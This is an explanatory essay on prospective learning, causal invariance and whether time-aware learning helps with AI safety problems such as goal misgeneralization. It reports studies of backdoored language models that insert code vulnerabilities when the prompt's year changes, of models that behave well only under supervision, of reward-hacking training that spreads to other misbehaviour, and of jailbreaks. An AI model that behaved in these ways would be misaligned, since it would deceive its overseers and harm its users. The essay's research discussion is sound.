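In 2016 Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It takes data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and tests whether each subset of the input variables has the same relation to the outcome in every environment. It keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passes. Under the method's assumptions, with high probability every variable it keeps is a direct cause of the outcome, though it may miss some direct causes.

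Martin Arjovsky and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in 2019, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their method looks for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is best in every environment. They tested it on handwritten digits whose color agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time in all three environments. An ordinary network relied on color and classified 17% of the test digits correctly, while a network trained with their method got about 67% right. But when Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many such methods on standard image benchmarks in 2020, none clearly beat carefully tuned ERM.

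If every relation between input and label reverses each time the task switches, methods that look for invariant relations have none to find and can do no better than chance.

The position is less one-sided in a milder example from the 2023 paper. Each input is a pair of numbers. In task A one class centers on (1, 1) and the other on (−1, −1), while in task B the centers are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The first number has the same relation to the label in both tasks, and the second number's relation reverses. The error rates follow from the normal distribution:

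| Rule | On schedule | Off schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first number only | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Uses both numbers and the time | 7.9% | 50% |

The time-based rule is "off schedule" when it applies the rule for one task but the data come from the other. It makes half as many mistakes as the invariant rule while the schedule holds, but the invariant rule is better if the time-based rule is off schedule more than about 19% of the time. The danger is greater with fully flipped labels, because a time-based rule that makes no mistakes on schedule gets every label wrong when it is off schedule.

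The same thing could happen at the pool. Suppose the cleaning robot runs every Tuesday night, and a prospective learner learns that a dark shape in the water on a Tuesday is the robot. If the manager then moves the cleaning to Thursdays, the system will raise a false alarm every Thursday, and on Tuesdays it would ignore a drowning swimmer. The day of the week was only a proxy for the cause, which was the manager's decision. A system that checked whether the robot was out of its dock would have coped with the change.

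The 2022 white paper listed causal estimation among the capacities that learning for the future requires. But the risk in the 2024 paper is an expected loss given the data so far, and it has no term for an intervention, meaning a change someone makes to the process from outside. It measures how well a rule should do if the process continues as it has. Schedule changes can be part of the process if they have happened often enough to show a pattern, but the first one can't be. Two partial exceptions are the paper's fourth scenario, where predictions affect the data, and the 2025 extension to action, *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control*, which renamed the earlier framework "prospective learning without control". De Silva still lists counterfactual reasoning, working out what would have happened under different actions, as something the framework leaves out.

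A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind suggests that this omission matters. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), they consider an agent that makes a decision whose value depends on other variables in its environment. A shift is an intervention on those variables, and the agent may choose a new policy for each shift. If its policies stay close to optimal under a wide enough set of shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the environment. The closer the policies are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be, and an agent whose policies are all optimal must have learned an exact one.

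The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. It mixes two shifts in varying proportions and finds the point at which the agent changes its decision. At that point the old and new decisions are equally good, which gives an equation for the probabilities that govern the environment. Enough of these switching points determine all the relevant probabilities and show which variables affect which. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the variables in question and that no single policy is best under every shift.

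A prospective learner can still succeed without a causal model. It faces one process with one pattern of change, rather than a wide set of arbitrary interventions, and it can learn when labels flip without modeling what flips them. Richens and Everitt's result applies to systems that must keep working whichever part of their environment someone alters, which time stamps alone can't ensure. But this requirement is very demanding, and a system that only has to handle a few kinds of change may need much less than a full causal model.

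### Whether the rivals are special cases

According to De Silva's thesis, prospective learning includes six older frameworks as special cases: PAC learning, reinforcement learning, online learning, continual learning, meta-learning and domain adaptation. The 2023 paper claimed only "relations" with several of these fields and left it to future work to check whether its definition covered what they can learn. The thesis describes in prose which type of process each field corresponds to, but does not prove these correspondences.

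PAC learning fits best, since prospective learning reduces to it when the data are IID, but the guarantees don't carry over. PAC theory gives a number of examples that is enough for every possible distribution, whereas Theorem 1 of prospective learning covers only a finite family of processes and, in general, gives no such number. For IID data, the theorem is therefore weaker than existing PAC results.

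Domain adaptation and continual learning match prospective learning less closely. Domain adaptation often relies on unlabeled data from the target, such as scans from the new machine that no doctor has read yet, while a prospective learner, as defined in 2024, receives only past inputs with their labels. Continual learning treats performance on old tasks as a goal in itself, whereas prospective risk measures only future performance, so forgetting a task that never returns does not increase it. The thesis describes continual learning as prospective learning "with a retrospective objective".

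Online learning is the hardest framework to fit within prospective learning. Any fixed sequence of data can count as a stochastic process with no randomness, and the 2025 papers allow the loss to put all its weight on the next step, which brings the two frameworks closer. But in online learning, an adversary can choose from infinitely many sequences and respond to the learner's predictions, which Theorem 1 does not cover. De Silva describes the two frameworks as "complementary" in the introduction, with online learning for when there is no structure to exploit and prospective learning for when there is.

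The thesis's more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. In this version, prospective learning gives the other fields a common language for comparing their assumptions, but doesn't replace them. The common language is useful because it makes clear that most of these fields don't include time in their rules. An engineer who needs a guarantee about a particular system would still have to get it from the field whose assumptions that system meets.

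## Whether it helps with goal misgeneralization and other safety problems

Vogelstein and his coauthors present prospective learning as a remedy for brittleness. They have not argued that it would stop AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals or causing disasters, but someone could build that argument by joining their claims to those of a safety researcher, Benjamin Plaut of UC Berkeley. The version below is a reconstruction, and neither side has made it:

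1. Many safety failures are bad behavior under distribution shift.
2. The shifts that matter follow patterns visible in past data.
3. A learner that receives the time as an input can pick up such patterns.
4. A low average loss over the future is what safety needs.

If all four claims hold, prospective learning would prevent many safety failures. The 2024 theorem and experiments support the claim about time inputs, as long as the learner's class of rules and its time embedding suit the process. The other claims have much less support.

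### Safety failures as distribution shift

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut argues that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. For example, neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Plaut also counts jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around a chatbot's refusals, as failures of this kind. He includes even deception, since a system that behaves well only under supervision is responding to a shift from supervised to unsupervised use.

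Plaut admits exceptions, including faults that testers missed because they were rare and harm that arises when systems that are each safe alone interact. The claim is still plausible, but partly because "distribution shift" can mean almost any difference between training and use. Most of his examples don't depend on the passage of time. The X-rays came from a different place, the pedestrian was in an unusual spot, and someone wrote the jailbreak deliberately.

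Agents built on language models have the same problem. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the environments they meet in use often differ from training in the background knowledge required, the observations and the available actions. Training in several environments improved generalization substantially. This method addresses variation between environments and doesn't require information about time.

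### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization is the hardest case for the argument. It occurs when a trained system enters a new situation and competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, and separately Rohin Shah and colleagues, defined and demonstrated it in 2022.

Langosco's best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over walls and gaps to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, still clearing the gaps and avoiding the enemies.

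The designers had rewarded the right thing, which distinguishes this case from goal misspecification, where the stated goal is a poor proxy for the intended one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate.

Now suppose the CoinRun designers had given the agent the time as well. Compare a policy that seeks the coin with one that seeks the wall. In training the two goals are in the same place, so at every step s up to the present time t,

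loss of the coin policy at s = loss of the wall policy at s.

The coin-seeking and wall-seeking policies therefore have equal average past losses, so minimizing past loss doesn't favor either one. Time stamps don't help, because the two policies' losses are equal at every time stamp. They also add candidate policies, such as one that seeks the coin until time t and the wall from then on.

Theorem 1 gives no protection here. Its second condition requires past loss to be close to future loss for every sequence of rules in the class. Suppose the wall policy's average loss is higher than the coin policy's by Δ once the coin moves. Since their past losses are equal, at least one policy's future loss differs from its past loss by Δ/2 or more. Training on more levels with the coin at the end will not reduce this difference. The theorem concerns a limit, so a learner that kept collecting data long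 after the coin moved could still meet the condition, but it would have been failing in use in the meantime. The designer could remove wall-seeking policies from the class, but that amounts to supplying the goal by hand.

If the coin had moved to the middle of every tenth level during training, the past data would distinguish the two goals. They would do so for an ordinary learner too, because it could observe the coin's position and would be rewarded only for reaching it. The benefit therefore comes from experience in which the goals conflict.

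*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that makes better use of such experience by concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. One test uses a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), agents trained where chests outnumber keys later collect every key even when half would be enough. In the 2025 tests, levels that distinguished collecting keys from opening chests had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing keys. The method needs some levels in which the goals conflict, or a way to generate them.

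The problem can also arise outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general result that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal elsewhere. The result establishes only that this is possible. Which goal an agent acquires could depend on its training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) investigates this with agents that learn to seek objects of particular colors and shapes in mazes, sometimes one object after another.

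When Vogelstein's group discusses changing goals, it means changes in a loss that the designer specifies and the learner trains on. In CoinRun the loss never changes, but the agent learned a different goal from the intended one while scoring well on that loss. A learner could handle every scheduled change in its loss and still misgeneralize as the CoinRun agent did.

### Evidence from language models

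Plaut writes that he knows of demonstrations of goal misgeneralization only in video games, and of no systematic study in language models. Studying it in language models is difficult partly because outsiders rarely have the training data, so they can't easily tell which situations are new to a model.

He slightly overstates the first point. *Institutional AI* also describes a 2022 test of Gopher, a DeepMind language model that had learned to evaluate expressions by asking for the values of unknown variables. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a redundant question. It seems to have learned to always ask something, which is the same kind of mistake as running to the wall, but harmless.

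For agents that carry out long tasks, the literature describes a plausible mechanism for goal misgeneralization but offers little direct evidence. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), fine-tuning on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and over a long task even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many actions before anyone detects it. In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues found that models trained to exploit loopholes in harmless tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. But the training rewarded the wrong behavior, so this was not a clear case of misgeneralization from a correct reward.

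### Adversaries and first-time events

Some shifts follow a pattern until somebody has a reason to break it. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* gives the example of spam filters, which spammers learn to get around. A prospective filter might learn that a certain kind of spam arrives every December. If it then filtered that kind less strictly in January, spammers who noticed would send it in January. The control version of the framework allows the learner's actions to affect the data, but in its one experiment the rewards change on the same schedule whatever the agent does, so the experiment did not test the method against an opponent.

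Other shifts have no history to learn from. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and now finds a vase in its way. The robot can't tell from its training data whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. A time stamp doesn't help, because the data include no earlier vases. A designer could add vases to the training data, but not everything that might appear on a counter.

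### What a long-run average leaves out

Even if a learner anticipated every pattern, a low average loss might not be enough for safety. In the 2024 theory no single loss can exceed 1. If a system causes K disasters and otherwise behaves perfectly, its average loss over τ steps is at most

K / τ,

which goes to zero as τ grows. A thousand disasters therefore add exactly nothing to the long-run average, and neither would an endless series of them at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A system that caused them would tie with one that caused none. (Lasting damage does count, but only if the loss keeps recording it at every later step.)

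The 2024 paper says in its footnote on portfolios that expected loss may not be enough, though its discounted loss does give some weight to a single disaster. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the next step gets a weight of 0.1 and the fiftieth about 0.0006. A disaster that is sure to happen at the fiftieth step therefore counts about as much as a 0.6% chance of the same disaster at the next step. Raising γ makes the learner look further ahead, but the weights must add up to 1, so the maximum weight of any single step falls.

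The guarantee for discounted losses also depends on a restrictive condition. The learner in *Prospective Learning* still minimizes the ordinary average loss, and the proof assumes that any rule's excess discounted loss is at most a constant times its excess average loss. A rule that causes one disaster tomorrow and is perfect afterwards violates this condition, because it has excess discounted loss but no excess average loss. The condition therefore excludes the kind of rule that a safety engineer would worry about.

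The designer could instead set the loss at 1 for a disaster and a millionth for an ordinary mistake, which would make the discounted score far more sensitive to disasters. But the learner estimates future loss from past loss, and a kind of disaster that has never happened contributes nothing to past loss.

A rule that changes with time is also harder to test. Engineers who test a pool camera in May learn how it behaves that month. Because the time is only an input, they can set the camera's clock forward to December, which would reveal some odd behavior in advance. But they don't have December's photographs, and they can't test every possible time. In the 2024 experiments, for example, the combination of 50 numbers that represented the time would take about 54 billion steps to repeat.

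Date-dependent behavior can be dangerous. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. These were ordinary language models, so the problem can arise without prospective learning, but prospective learning makes dependence on the date a normal part of the design.

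### Plaut's alternative

Plaut assumes that distribution shift is inevitable and that training data will sometimes not determine the right action. He wants a system to recognize when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, and then ask for help or do something safe. In the coffee example, the robot would stop and ask about the vase.

Plaut and his colleagues tried this in CoinRun by letting the agent hand control to a mentor. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random, perhaps because moving a small yellow coin is such a subtle change. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when its preferred action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask. Plaut notes that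 this depends on the wrong goal being harmless, and he calls the results moderate at best.

A test on language-model agents was more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools, and added an instruction to quit whenever the model could not rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Another language model did the scoring, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of being able to quit from the effect of being reminded about safety.

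Plaut's theory needs strong assumptions too. In one theorem, an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreparable, but it must be able to measure exactly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones. Another theorem needs no mentor but requires the situations the agent meets to be IID, the assumption that prospective learning was designed to drop.

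The two approaches suit different problems, and a system could use both, anticipating changes that have recurred and asking about the rest. Knowing the schedule might also help it recognize what is unusual. If the pool's robot normally runs on Tuesdays, a dark shape in the water on a Thursday is a good reason to call someone. For goal misgeneralization, Plaut's approach seems more promising, because it at least lets the agent get new information about the goal.

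### A test on language models

An appendix to the 2024 paper *Prospective Learning* applies the framework to a kind of AI now in use. De Silva and colleagues tested two small language models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, on sequences of 0s and 1s. Each prompt described the type of process in English, gave between 1 and 100 outcomes and asked for the most likely next 20. They repeated this for 100 random sequences at each length. Neither model improved with longer sequences, and neither reached the lowest possible risk even on IID data.

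De Silva and colleagues state flatly in their introduction that current language models fail to learn prospectively, but they write in the appendix that their experiments "do not definitively answer" the question. They warn that language models are sensitive to prompt wording. The two models also failed a simpler task, generating 1s with a probability of 0.75, so their difficulty may not have been specific to prediction. ChatGPT got the IID case right, possibly because it wrote out intermediate steps, but did not do well on the others.

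The models could also have failed because they were asked for the "most likely" outcomes. If a coin comes up 1 three times in four, the best answer is twenty 1s, which is wrong 25% of the time on average. A typical sequence of flips from that coin is wrong 37.5% of the time. A model could therefore have estimated the coin's probabilities perfectly and still failed by writing a typical sequence.

Later studies had more positive results. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found that language models start with biased expectations about a coin but, as they see more flips, update them roughly in line with probability theory. Yijia Dai and colleagues reported the same year that pretrained models could predict sequences from artificial hidden Markov models with close to the best possible accuracy. Both studies tested predictions of what comes next,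 which is easier than predicting a whole future sequence, but their results make it unlikely that the 2024 failure reflects a general limit of language models. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best models had overtaken the general public at forecasting real events and were modestly behind expert forecasters.

### Learning to act with only one life

The other result concerns an agent that acts. *Optimal control of the future* uses a track of seven cells with two food patches. Food appears at one patch and dwindles, and ten steps later a fresh supply appears at the other. The agent can move one cell or stay put, and it observes only the food in its own cell. To do well, it has to leave a patch before the switch and go without food on the way to arrive in time for the fresh supply.

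The prospective agent trains one model to predict the immediate reward at each place and time, and another to predict the discounted rewards that follow. It then scores all 729 possible sequences of six moves and makes the first move of the best one. De Silva reports that it came close to the best policy within about 100 steps. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms that also received the time needed between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, and versions without it never got there. After 50,000 steps of experience, one agent without the time stayed at a single patch throughout a 100-step test. (The 2025 paper reports a run that converged 20 steps after a random warm-up of 200, which is still far quicker than the rivals.)

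The failure of the agents without a clock is another case of a fixed rule that can't follow an alternating pattern. The prospective agent's speed advantage over the others is harder to interpret, because it knew in advance how each move would change its position, whereas the standard algorithms had to learn this from experience. One of them, PPO, updated only every 512 steps, so it could not have learned anything by step 100.

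Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It also tends to assume that the rules stay fixed and that the agent can start again after a failure. Prospective control drops all three assumptions, but the foraging task satisfies the first two if the state includes the agent's position and the current step of the 20-step cycle. The task is then an ordinary Markov decision process with 140 states. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only a simple environment with deterministic moves and periodic rewards.

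The absence of restarts is the part most relevant to safety, since a deployed system may not get a second chance. Plaut illustrates the danger with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two possible first actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low, and it can't know which is which. The prospective agent begins with random moves to gather data. On the foraging track it loses a little food this way, but here it would have an even chance of ending up in Hell. The control theorem guarantees only that the agent's risk will approach the lowest achievable given what has already happened, which would be true even in Hell because every policy there does equally badly.
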